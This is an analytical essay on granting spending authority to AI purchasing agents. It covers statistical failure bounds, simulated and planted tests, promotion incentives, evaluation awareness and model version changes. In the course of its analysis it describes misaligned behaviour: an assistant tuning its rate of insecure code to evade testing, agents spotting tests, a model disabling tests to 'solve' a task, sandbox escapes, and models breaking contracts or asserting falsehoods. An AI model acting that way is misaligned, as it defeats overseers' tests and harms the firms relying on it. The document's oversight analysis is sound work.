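The bound also assumes that the review catches every failure. If it catches only half, the firm has to double the bound, so after 50 purchases that all passed review, the failure rate could still be as high as 11.6%. If it catches one in five, the failure rate could be as high as 29%. False alarms can make a good agent look unreliable. If the review wrongly fails 2% of good purchases, even a perfect agent has only a 36% chance of passing 50 in a row.

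Negotiated prices are especially hard to judge. If an agent buys a machine for $4,600, the firm does not know whether the supplier would have accepted $4,200. Estimating the agent's average overpayment may be better than marking each deal as a pass or fail, but this requires a benchmark price. Even with a good benchmark, if prices typically vary by 15% for reasons unrelated to the agent, the firm needs about 216 purchases to estimate the average to within two percentage points.

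### Faster ways to get evidence

A clean record alone cannot settle whether very rare failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate from the record alone. Aviation engineers also test components under extreme conditions and model how they might fail. A firm can likewise test its purchasing agent under extreme conditions and model how it might fail, as well as counting its ordinary purchases.

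Simulated purchases are the quickest source of evidence. An agent may complete 3,000 of them in less time than 50 real ones, and the firm can set the seller's lowest acceptable price in advance, so it knows how good each deal was. Simulation can also expose faults that don't show up in a few live cases. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. A simulated test traced the misses to a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

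But 3,000 clean simulations bound the failure rate only for purchases like the simulated ones. When Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare, their best method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements they had listed. A test's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Princeton reports that some agents went straight to websites that held the solutions to the research tasks, and that file names had revealed which benchmark they were taking.

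Planted cases are useful when dangerous situations are rare. Suppose one invoice in 500 is fraudulent and the agent makes no other kind of mistake. If the firm plants 59 fraudulent invoices among the real ones and the agent rejects them all, it probably misses fewer than 5% of frauds. That is fewer than one failure in 10,000 invoices, and it would take about 30,000 ordinary invoices to show the same thing without planted cases. The estimate holds only if the firm knows how common fraud is and the planted invoices resemble real frauds. The test doesn't measure how well the agent catches kinds of fraud that nobody thought to plant.

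The firm can gain even more by testing its safeguards separately. Suppose a bad contract goes through only if the agent misreads it and an automated check then misses the error. If the firm tests each of them 300 times without a failure, and their failures are independent, it can put the chance of a bad contract below about one in 40,000. Showing this directly would take about 120,000 clean contracts. But if the same contracts cause both to fail, all 600 tests are testing for one shared fault, and the bound rises to one in 200. A firm that uses the same model to buy and to check has good reason to expect such shared failures.

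*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. It finds that the answer also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. In one test, a model failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the model back to the start, this record keeps its chance of completing the task below 1% over 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence and assuming that test conditions match real ones. If the model keeps its progress, that 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. Similarly, a supplier trying to talk a purchasing agent into a bad deal has a much better chance if each new conversation picks up where the last one ended.

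Auditing purchases the agent has already made provides more evidence than ordinary reviews of them. If an ordinary review catches one failure in five and an audit catches nine in ten, 50 clean audits lower the highest possible failure rate from 29% to about 6.5%. Only the audited purchases count towards this tighter bound. The firm should choose them at random within each size range and audit a larger share of the big ones, since there are fewer of them. To judge a price, an auditor can ask other suppliers what they would have charged, but those suppliers have little reason to quote seriously for an order they can no longer win.

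## Whether the promise of more discretion motivates an AI agent

The calculations in the last section were based on the assumption that the prospect of more discretion does not make the agent behave better. The promise of a higher cap next year can improve a purchase today only if the agent values later discretion, expects to be the one that uses it, knows that its choices affect its record, and believes that the firm will keep its promise. A human buyer who hopes for a bigger budget usually meets the first three conditions without anyone arranging it, but a software agent may meet none of the four.

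### What the agent stands to gain

In the earlier ten-purchase example, the agent gained by overspending and could gain more under a higher cap. A biased AI agent may gain nothing in either case. If purchasing software overpays because its price list is outdated, it loses nothing by paying less, and a higher cap only lets it repeat the mistake on larger orders. To stop the overpayment, the firm should correct the price list.

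Asking an agent what it values doesn't help much. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), frontier models from three labs are better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies are their own. A model's statement that it values autonomy may only reflect its predictions about AI systems in general.

Behavior is better evidence, but it varies a lot. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Five other models never attacked under either wording. These models are old, and the percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each condition may have had only six trials. Still, a firm can't assume that its agent cares about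 its own future just because another model seemed to.

The firm could supply the missing preference by telling the agent to aim for a higher cap. But a model that follows that instruction would probably also follow a simpler one not to overspend. The simpler instruction is also safer, because an agent trying to earn a higher cap has a reason to hide its failures. Telling the agent to aim for a higher cap might be useful if the firm can recognize a good purchase afterwards but can't describe one in advance.

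### Who gets the promotion

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, treats an AI agent's discount factor, δ, as something its owner can design. The discount factor depends on whether the agent's identity, memory and record carry over from one task to the next. If the owner wipes them after every task, δ is zero, and nothing that happens later can affect what the agent does now.

Suppose an agent gets a reward worth 10 for each success that the firm verifies. Careful work succeeds 90% of the time but reduces the agent's payoff by 4, while careless work succeeds 60% of the time with no such reduction. If the firm verifies every success, careful work is worth 5 per task to the agent and careless work is worth 6. In Su's model, careless work ends the rewards, so the agent works carefully if 5/(1 − δ) is at least 6, meaning δ is at least about 0.17. If the firm verifies only half of the successes,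 the two values fall to 0.5 and 3, and the required δ rises to about 0.83. The formula assumes that careless work always ends the rewards and careful work never does. If either assumption failed, the required δ would be higher.

Memory helps only if it contains the relevant information. An agent could remember every supplier it has dealt with and still not know that a reviewer rejected its last three contracts. Su's proposed system gives the agent a short statement before each task, listing its budget, level of authority, bonus terms and next review date.

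A firm could state the same rule to an agent that remembers nothing, but a later copy would get the added discretion. Whether a model treats a later copy's discretion as its own is an open question, and a new version may replace the model before the firm grants any.

The promise of promotion also motivates copies less if they work at the same time and share one record. Suppose ten copies lose their promotion if any of them fails, and each has a 5% chance of failing by accident. If one copy holds back, there is still only a 63% chance that none of the other nine fails. To motivate that copy, the higher cap must be worth about 1.6 times as much to it as it would if the copy had its own record.

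### Whether the agent can believe the firm

Purchasing software can't leave if the firm that owns it breaks a promise, so the firm has to make the promise believable another way, such as by having the payment system raise the cap automatically. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 game in which language models played both principals and agents. The models preferred contracts with enforceable incentives to ones that relied on trust.

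An agent with memory can compare what the firm promised with what it did, but one without memory has only the prompt to go on. The firm can easily write a promise in a prompt whether or not it intends to keep it.

### Training on the score

Training can produce good behaviour even if the agent holds none of these beliefs. If a developer trains an agent on the same score that decides promotion, training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, even if the agent doesn't know that promotion exists.

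| Condition | No memory between tasks | Memory of its record | Trained on the promotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values later discretion | Only if its prompt or training makes it do so | Only if its prompt or training makes it do so | Not needed |
| Expects to use it | A later copy would use it | Plausible while the memory lasts | Not needed |
| Knows that its choices affect the record | Only if the prompt explains the rule | Yes, if it remembers the rule and its reviews | Not needed |
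| Believes the firm | Has only the prompt to go on | Can check earlier promises | Not needed |

The drawback of training on the score is that the agent learns to raise it, which may not be the same as buying well. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that "solved" a difficult coding task by disabling the tests. If a purchasing score rewards consistency, as AWS's does, training on it could teach the agent to keep using one supplier when a second quote would save money. The score is then weaker evidence for promotion, because the agent has been trained to raise it.

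The length of time over which training scores the agent also matters. If the developer scores each purchase separately, the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything now for a higher spending cap later. If the developer scores long simulated careers that include promotions, the agent could learn to hold back early and overspend after promotion. The promise of more discretion needs an agent with this kind of patience to work as a reward, but the same patience would also lead the agent to mimic trustworthy behavior until it is promoted.

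### What the experiments have tested

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether language models act differently when their later autonomy depends on their performance. The closest experiments vary what the model is told in the prompt about rewards or the future.

Su ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks whose results could be checked. Wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources, such as a stronger model or more computation, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that having more resources helps an agent, but not that the prospect of getting them makes it try harder.

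Su also simulated 3,000-task careers, in which the full incentive scheme more than doubled the return on resources. But the simulated agent responded to incentives because Su programmed it to, setting its δ to 0.5 under the full scheme and to zero under a fixed prompt. The scheme also sent harder tasks to stronger models, which would help even if the agent didn't respond to incentives.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, found that offering models tips or threatening them did not meaningfully affect how well they answered difficult academic questions. This is weak evidence about whether the promise of more discretion motivates an agent. A model that doesn't know the answer to a hard question can't produce it by trying harder, but a purchasing agent that tries harder can ask for another quote.

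The best evidence that telling a model about the future can change its conduct comes from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out simulated 11-week supply contracts, with instructions to maximize their own gains. Against cooperative partners, the models broke the contract first in 16–90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, usually withholding the last payment once it had received all the goods. Telling models not to break contracts first, or that the parties would deal with each other repeatedly, cut these rates to 2.8–13.1%.

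Withholding only the last payment is consistent with caring about a partner's future cooperation. But the prompt promised repeat business, not wider authority. A plain prohibition also worked, so the models may have taken the mention of repeated dealings as a hint about how to behave. The prompt also gave them their selfish goal, so the results don't show what they would want otherwise.

A firm could test its own agent more directly by giving two groups of identical copies the same purchases and telling only one group about the promotion rule. If both groups buy equally well, the promise isn't motivating them. A third group should get a plain instruction to be careful, in case any reminder has the same effect. The firm would need about 1,500 purchases in each group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 3%.

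### Whom else the promise reaches

A promotion rule can affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent is indifferent to promotion, because the people who build, sell and run it can gain from it. Suppose a vendor charges a customer 0.5% of the purchases its agent makes without approval. If promotion raises these purchases from $50,000 to $400,000 a month, the vendor earns an extra $21,000 a year from that customer. An improvement that costs $30,000 would pay for itself within a year if it won the agent promotion with ten such customers, but not with only one.

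The vendor cares about the score, though, and only indirectly about the purchases. If it could get the same promotions by spending $5,000 on tuning the software to the firm's review, it would probably do that first. The developer of the underlying model has even less reason to care about the purchases, because it may supply thousands of vendors and one firm's spending cap hardly affects its income.

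The employee who runs the agent may also want it promoted, because they would then have fewer requests to approve. To get it promoted, they can improve its instructions, but they can also send it only easy purchases or approve its work without reading it. The firm needs to know who benefits from a promotion and which parts of the record they control.

### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

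*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies a market where AI agents, or the people behind them, can cheat and then return under a new name. In each period, an agent either earns an honest fee or takes a share of the money it handles and starts again with almost no reputation. A good reputation attracts business, so the agent has more to lose by cheating but also more money it could take.

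Cheating pays if

amount taken + value of starting again > value of staying honest + re-entry cost + forfeited deposit.

In the baseline case, an honest agent earns 6% of the money it handles, and one that cheats can take 70%. Suppose an agent with the best possible reputation handles $100,000 a period. On that scale, returning under a new name costs $5,000, and the new name attracts $1,000 of business a period. To keep the sums simple, assume that reputation changes too slowly to matter, that honest work costs nothing and that there is no deposit.

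| Discount factor per period | Money handled per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $40,000 | $24,000 | $23,500 |
| 0.9 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,500 |
| 0.95 | $40,000 | $48,000 | $24,100 |
| 0.95 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $66,100 |

At δ = 0.9, the agent with the better reputation and larger business cheats, while the one with the smaller business stays honest. Each extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to what a cheat can take but 60 cents to the value of staying honest. At δ = 0.95, each extra dollar adds $1.20 to the value of staying honest, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. In general, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when θ(1 − δ) is greater than f, where θ is the share a cheat can take and f is the honest fee.

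A deposit of 10% of the money handled would keep the larger agent honest at δ = 0.9 by cutting the value of cheating to about $55,500. The deposit also burdens honest agents. If tying it up costs 3% a period, the value of staying honest falls from $60,000 to $57,000. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit can also lead an honest agent to put less effort into its work. They also find that cheating is generally less attractive when the cheat has to start again than when it keeps part of its reputation.

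A spending cap that rises with the agent's record works much like this kind of reputation. Each increase makes the position more valuable to whoever profits from it, but also raises the amount that person could take, for example through secret payments from a supplier. A firm that relies on the vendor's fear of losing business should check that a higher cap raises the vendor's honest income enough to offset what it could gain from misconduct. If it doesn't, a deposit or a contract that makes the vendor pay for losses can cover the difference. The vendor also has more to lose if its customers tell one another about misconduct.

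### An agent that cannot tell a test from real work

An agent with no memory is hard to reward, but it may be easier to test. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider a principal who cannot restrict or punish a possibly misaligned AI but can give it simulated tasks that it cannot tell from real ones. If she commits to a testing plan, a misaligned AI that misbehaves often will probably fail a test before it does any real work. To pass, it must misbehave so rarely that it also behaves well during most of its real work.

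Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant. A company tests it 1,000 times and, if it never misbehaves in the tests, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant gains from writing insecure code in real use, and gets nothing from honest work or from being rejected. Since it can't tell tests from real use, it has to choose one rate of misbehaviour for both.

| Rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Insecure programs if it passes | Expected number |
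|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

A misaligned assistant does best by misbehaving about once in 1,000 tasks. If the company initially thought the assistant was equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, a clean test still leaves a 27% chance that it is misaligned. A company that wrongly assumed a misaligned assistant would misbehave at a fixed rate of 1% of tasks would put that chance below one in 20,000.

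With 10,000 tests instead, the assistant does best by writing about one insecure program in every 10,000. It still has a 37% chance of passing, but if it passes, it writes only about one insecure program in real use. The extra tests make the misaligned assistants that pass behave better, but they don't catch more misaligned assistants.

However, if the assistant values honest work even a thousandth as much as misbehaviour, its best choice under the same formula is never to misbehave. So when every task might be a test, even a small wish to keep its job can have a large effect on its behaviour.

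This depends on the agent being unable to recognize real work. Suppose one real task in 100 contains a giveaway, such as a payment that could only have gone through a real bank, and no test does. The assistant does best by misbehaving only when it sees a giveaway. With this strategy, it passes every test, however many there are, and writes about 100 insecure programs in real use. With 1,000 tests, the strategy is its best one if more than about one real task in 1,000 contains a giveaway. Giveaways that appear only in tests do less harm. If an agent recognizes half of the 1,000 tests, only the other 500 deter it, and the rate of misbehaviour that serves it best roughly doubles.

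Chen and colleagues find that testing can still screen out bad agents if the principal cannot commit to a plan, or if the agent sees partial clues. But without commitment, testing helps only if the agent can't tell which tasks are real. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in nearly all cases of one test, a new model suspected it might be in an evaluation.

Tests can still be useful when an agent suspects it is being tested. An agent that suspects a test during every purchase, including the real ones, has a reason to behave well throughout. Tests become a problem if the agent is more suspicious in them than in real work, which a firm can measure only by looking at both. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) warns that an agent that can tell tests from real work may hide its intentions during testing to get deployed.

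The memory that makes a reward scheme possible can also undermine the tests. An agent that remembers its purchases may notice that some suppliers never delivered anything and conclude that those orders were tests. A firm that wants both a reward scheme and effective tests could let the agent remember its score and level but not the individual purchases behind them.

### Limiting what the agent can influence

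If neither rewards nor tests can show whether an agent is trustworthy, the firm can limit how much its results depend on the agent being trustworthy. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who takes an AI's advice on which patients to treat, without knowing whether the AI wants to help or to do harm. The designer controls what the AI knows about each patient. She also knows how many patients need the treatment, so the AI can't lie about the total.

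Suppose 25 of 100 patients need a treatment that gains 1 if given to someone who needs it and loses 1 otherwise. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets zero. If she gives the AI full information, a helpful AI can choose the 25 who need treatment, gaining 25, and a harmful one can choose 25 who don't, losing 25. If she gives it only a fact that distinguishes one patient from the other 99, she can gain or lose at most 1. Fudenberg and Liang call the two extremes the trust point and the distrust point. In this example, every step from distrust towards trust raises the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount.

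In this example, a designer who averages the best and worst cases should trust the AI fully if she gives the best case more than half the weight, and otherwise not at all. Partial discretion makes sense if she can't tolerate the full loss, or if she will learn something from a small trial. When the odds that treatment is needed are closer to even, a harmful AI has more ways to mislead her. Partial discretion can then be the best hedge, even for a designer who averages the two cases.

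A purchasing firm can let an agent decide only a fixed share of the firm's spending. This limit works even if the agent has no interest in promotion and can recognize every test. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling that an agent's own record can't raise. It accepts that such a record may show the agent is reliable, but calls for outside evidence, such as an independent audit, before anyone treats the agent as secure.

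### Choosing good agents without motivating them

A promotion scheme can be worth having even if it motivates no agents. Suppose half of a firm's agents fail on 1% of purchases and half on 5%, whatever the firm promises. The firm promotes those that complete 100 purchases without a failure. About 37% of the better agents succeed, compared with 0.6% of the worse ones. The average failure rate is 3% among all the agents and about 1.1% among those promoted, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

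Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a more general defence of delegating to agents whose values differ from the principal's. People already delegate to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. An agent must be almost perfectly aligned to be trusted with every kind of decision, but to be trusted with one particular kind it need only do better on average than the alternative. They add that an agent with wider reach meets different problems. A firm should therefore judge a promotion by the purchases the agent will handle afterwards.

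Selecting agents by their track record works better when they don't care about promotion, because they have no reason to behave better during the trial than they would afterward. A firm that relies on selection alone can therefore leave the promotion rule out of the agent's prompt.

But repeated selection can produce the same deception that a motive would. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. To screen out organisms that multiplied quickly, the researchers measured how fast each one multiplied during test episodes. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly in the tests and quickly the rest of the time, which required no planning on their part. If a vendor tries hundreds of configurations and keeps the ones that pass a customer's trial, it may end up with software that does well mainly in trials. The customer can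 guard against this by changing the trial between rounds and continuing to audit agents after promoting them.

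## What a track record is worth when the agent changes version

Suppose a firm raises its purchasing agent's spending cap in March because of its purchases over the winter. In April the vendor replaces the underlying model. The agent keeps its name, cap and record, but a different system now chooses the suppliers. The firm has to decide how far it can still rely on the winter purchases to predict how the agent will perform.

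### What the record is a record of

Strictly speaking, a track record is evidence only about the version that produced it, where a version is one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and memory. But an agent that remembers its purchases has a slightly different memory after each one, so no version would make more than one purchase, and the firm would have almost no evidence about any of them. The firm therefore has to judge which changes are likely to affect how the agent buys.

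Changes to an agent's memory, tools and smaller components are easy to overlook. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) also lists settings, learned skills and request routing. The table shows roughly how each kind of change affects a purchasing agent's record.

| What changes | Example | Most doubtful part of the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor moves to a newer model | All of it |
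| Instructions | A manager tells the agent to favour fast delivery | Prices and choice of supplier |
| Tools | The agent can now sign contracts itself | Anything it takes as evidence about signing |
| Memory | The firm clears the agent's notes on suppliers | Purchases where those notes helped |
| Settings | The vendor reduces how much the model reasons | Complicated contracts |

A model's settings can affect its performance in unexpected ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results from Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 did best at high effort, not maximum effort. Anthropic first gave the setting as maximum and corrected it two days later, so even a careful developer can lose track of which configuration produced a result.

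A product name doesn't reliably identify the model version an agent uses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards. One product can also use more than one model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. A laboratory's purchasing agent running on Fable 5.2 might therefore use one model for office supplies and another for some biological materials. Biology blocks fell by about 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so an update can also change how often the second model answers.

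The firm knows when to start a new count if the vendor announces a change, but otherwise it will mix the records of two different agents. Suppose the old version failed on one of its 1,000 purchases, and its unannounced replacement fails on two of its first 100. The combined failure rate is under 0.3%, although the new version fails about 2% of the time.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) warns that a provider can silently swap the model behind an agent without changing the description of what the agent can do. Developers can also limit a model without replacing it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 at first gave weaker help with some AI research without telling users. After developers and researchers objected, Anthropic changed the system so that it refused such requests or passed them to a less capable model, and told users in either case.

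A firm can look for silent changes by giving the agent the same test cases every week. If a change alters one answer in 20, a set of 59 cases has a 95% chance of showing at least one difference. But agents often answer the same case differently even when nothing has changed, so the firm first needs to know how much the answers normally vary. Requiring the vendor to announce every update would be simpler.

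### How far behaviour can move

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agents can reach. Pogorelec reports that in tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Anthropic released the two versions five months apart. A firm that had restricted an agent because of Mythos 5's conduct would have little reason to restrict Mythos 5.2 based on that record.

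Conduct can also get worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version between them, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. Suppose a firm has a standing instruction for its negotiating agent to mention a rival offer that does not exist. One version might refuse and the next might comply, and the firm could not foresee the change from a record of good prices.

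How a firm deploys a model can matter as much as which version it uses. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where access to something outside would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures that left the model unchanged, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, cut this by up to 96%. By comparison, the fall from 39% to 3.1% between versions of Mythos is about 92%, though the two tests count different kinds of conduct.

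Part of the improvement in Mythos may come from the model recognizing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Awareness at that rate would not explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 had behaved perfectly in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and exactly like Mythos 5 in the rest, its misbehaviour rate would still have been about 22%. But it may have recognized more than 43% of the sandbox tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

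### A new model or new rules

When a developer changes the model and the rules together, better results do not show which change helped. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Project Vend had a Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and ordering from suppliers. The shop lost money at first. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, but it also gave the agent better tools, made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent as its manager.

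The shop then did better. Anthropic thought the new procedures had helped a great deal, but it did not run the old model under the new procedures or the new model under the old ones. Project Vend therefore cannot show how much of the improvement would remain after another change of model.

A firm could find out by trying all four combinations on the same simulated purchases. Suppose it gets these failure rates:

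| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6% | 3% |
| New model | 5% | 1% |

The rules account for three or four points of the five-point fall, depending on which model is used, and the change of model accounts for the other one or two. The firm can keep its rules when the next model arrives, so it has some reason to expect most of the improvement to last. If the change of model had accounted for most of the fall, the record would be much less useful for predicting how the next version will perform. Detecting differences this small takes many hundreds of purchases for each combination of model and rules.

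### Two ways to carry evidence over

If the firm discards the old record at every update, it may never gather enough evidence for a high cap. The firm needs about 3,000 clean purchases to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. An agent that makes 20 purchases a day makes about 2,400 in four months, so it could never qualify if its model changed that often. Mythos had two updates in five months, and at that rate each version would make only about 1,500 purchases.

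One way to keep some of the evidence is to count each old success as a fraction, κ, of a new one. With κ = 0.1, 1,000 clean purchases by the old version count as 100, and the new version's failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Medical statisticians use the same method, called a power prior, to include evidence from earlier trials.

The firm should be slower to discount failures. If ten old failures counted as only one, a vendor could wipe out most of a bad record by releasing an update. The firm can reasonably give a failure less weight once the vendor has shown what caused it and that the new version no longer fails that way.

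Another way is to allow a chance, ε, that the new version behaves differently. If it does not, the whole old record applies, and if it does, none of the record applies. The expected failure rate is then

(1 − ε) × old version's failure rate + ε × failure rate if different.

If there is a 5% chance that the version is different, and a different version would fail 2% of the time, that possibility adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall probability of failure. No amount of evidence about the old version can reduce that contribution.

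The table applies both methods to the earlier example in which checking a purchase costs $5 and a failure loses the whole amount. It uses the average estimate of the old version's failure rate to show the highest cap the firm can justify before the new version has bought anything.

| Clean purchases by the old version | Expected failure rate, κ = 0.1 | Highest cap | Expected failure rate, ε = 5% | Highest cap |
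|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3% | $60 | 1.03% | $485 |
| 1,000 | 0.98% | $510 | 0.19% | $2,570 |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | $5,010 | 0.11% | $4,570 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | $50,010 | 0.10% | $4,950 |

Discounting the old record is the more cautious method while that record is short. When the record is very long, discounting becomes reckless, because it would let an untried version spend $50,000 at a time. The other method, which allows for the chance that the new version is different, keeps the cap below $5,000 however long the old record is. A firm with a short record could reasonably discount it, but one with tens of thousands of old purchases should use the other method.

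After 150 clean purchases by the new version, which take about eight days, the probability that it is different in this way falls from 5% to about 0.25%. The contribution of that possibility to the expected failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.005%. Even if the firm doesn't know how often a changed version would fail, 150 clean purchases bring the contribution down to about 0.013% or less, provided they resemble the purchases the agent will make under the higher cap.

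The starting value of ε is the weak point, because a firm can learn how often updates do harm only from the updates it has been through, and those are few. Bringing the average estimate down to 5% would take 18 harmless updates in a row, or nearly four years at the pace of Mythos. Firms that use the same model could pool their experience of past updates, but a bad update would affect all of them at once.

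Developers carry evidence over between versions less formally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but bases part of its safety case on a comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic had already rated the risk of misaligned conduct by Fable 5 as very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. This reasoning suits dangers that grow with capability. It is less reassuring for a purchasing firm, because a less capable model may misread more contracts.

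### When the agent's type can change

Most models in earlier sections treat the agent's type as fixed. Christopher Phelan drops this assumption in *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006), where a government changes type from time to time without the public seeing it. A trustworthy government never abuses the public's trust, and an opportunistic one may. After an abuse, the public knows the government was opportunistic, but trust gradually returns because the public also knows the type may since have changed.

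Suppose that each month an update has a 10% chance of turning a bad purchasing agent good and a 2% chance of turning a good one bad. When the firm catches the agent overcharging, the probability that the agent is good drops to zero. That probability rises to 10% after one month, about 45% after six months and 65% after a year, even if the firm sees no purchases in between, and it levels off at about 83%. Permanently demoting an agent like this makes little sense unless the firm uses demotion to deter misconduct.

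The same arithmetic limits how much the firm can trust a good agent. Even if the firm were certain today that the agent was good, it could be at most 98% sure next month.

In Phelan's model, an opportunistic government betrays the public at unpredictable times, because the public would guard against a betrayal it could foresee. Failures caused by a faulty software update aren't timed to catch users off guard. But a vendor that lowers quality to save money might time the change that way, and its customers would then be wrong to assume that trouble comes only after an announced release.

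In Steven Tadelis's model in *What's in a Name?* (1999), firms can buy and sell names, and customers see a name's record but not a change of owner. He proves that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If customers believed that only good firms bought them, they would pay extra for any service under a good name, and bad firms would want to buy one too. A vendor that puts a cheaper model behind a well-regarded product uses the product's good name much as a bad firm uses a name it has bought. Telling customers about the swap would remove the secrecy that Tadelis's result depends on.

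Change can also be useful. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), Bengt Holmström considers managers who work hard in order to seem able. At the start, nobody knows a manager's ability, including the manager. If that ability never changes, employers eventually learn it. Further good results then hardly affect their opinion, so the manager stops trying. If ability keeps drifting, recent results continue to matter, and the manager still has a reason to work hard.

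Suppose a manager's pay always equals the employer's current estimate of his ability, and his discount factor is 0.9 per period. The employer's initial uncertainty about his ability equals the noise in a single result. If his ability is fixed, improving his first result by one unit raises the present value of his later pay by about 1.56 units. The same improvement raises it by 0.15 units at the 50th result and 0.04 at the 200th. If his ability instead drifts each period by about a tenth of the noise in one result, the gain settles at about 0.46 units.

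A firm's opinion of its purchasing software matters to the vendor, even if it has no effect on the software itself. Customers keep watching a product that changes often, which gives the vendor a lasting reason to do well. Discarding the record at each update weakens that incentive, because a vendor with a new version due next month gains little from good results this month. Discounting the old record preserves some of the incentive.

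### What to do at an update

Mittal proposes that a change of version should make earlier evidence expire and force new tests. Evidence could also expire with age, and in one of his examples it is valid for 30 days. An agent that makes 20 purchases a day makes 600 in that time. In the earlier example, 600 purchases are just enough to justify a $1,000 cap by the stricter standard, but the agent could never qualify for a $5,000 cap. The proposal is based on theory and on a simulation that used no language models.

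*Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) describes a system for recording what coding agents do and proposes that an agent earn each level of autonomy by meeting measured targets. The agent would keep its level after an upgrade unless the upgrade pushed a measure past its limit, in which case it would be demoted automatically. One measure is how often an agent changes code and hands it back without any check after the last edit. This happened in an estimated 23.4% of cases in 45 sessions by one developer.

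That estimate could be anywhere from 17.1% to 35.7%, so a rise from 20% to 30% could go undetected. The prototype also records that a check took place but not whether the code passed. Khan and Kumar have not yet built the demotion rule.

Demotion leaves the agent's cap in place until something goes wrong, while expiry lowers the cap until the new version has a good record of its own. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and 5% of updates produce a bad version, which fails on 5% of purchases. If the firm notices every failure and demotes the agent after three, a bad update costs it about $3,000, which averages $150 across all updates. Under expiry, checking the first 150 purchases would almost certainly expose a bad version, but it costs $750 for every update, good or bad.

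Demotion is cheaper in that case, but only because the firm notices every failure. If it notices one in five, about 15 will occur before it notices three, and the average cost per update is then also $750. With a $5,000 cap, that cost is $3,750, and checking first is clearly better. The firm can therefore keep a small cap through an update if it has a demotion rule, but it should lower a large cap until it has checked some purchases.

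Shajari proposes a more selective rule. The system records which evidence supports each permission, and when something changes, it reconsiders only the permissions whose evidence is affected. A new tool for drafting emails need not affect an agent's authority to reorder paper. The method also responds to changes outside the agent. If the market for a raw material becomes far more volatile than it was during testing, the system can lower the agent's limit for that material.

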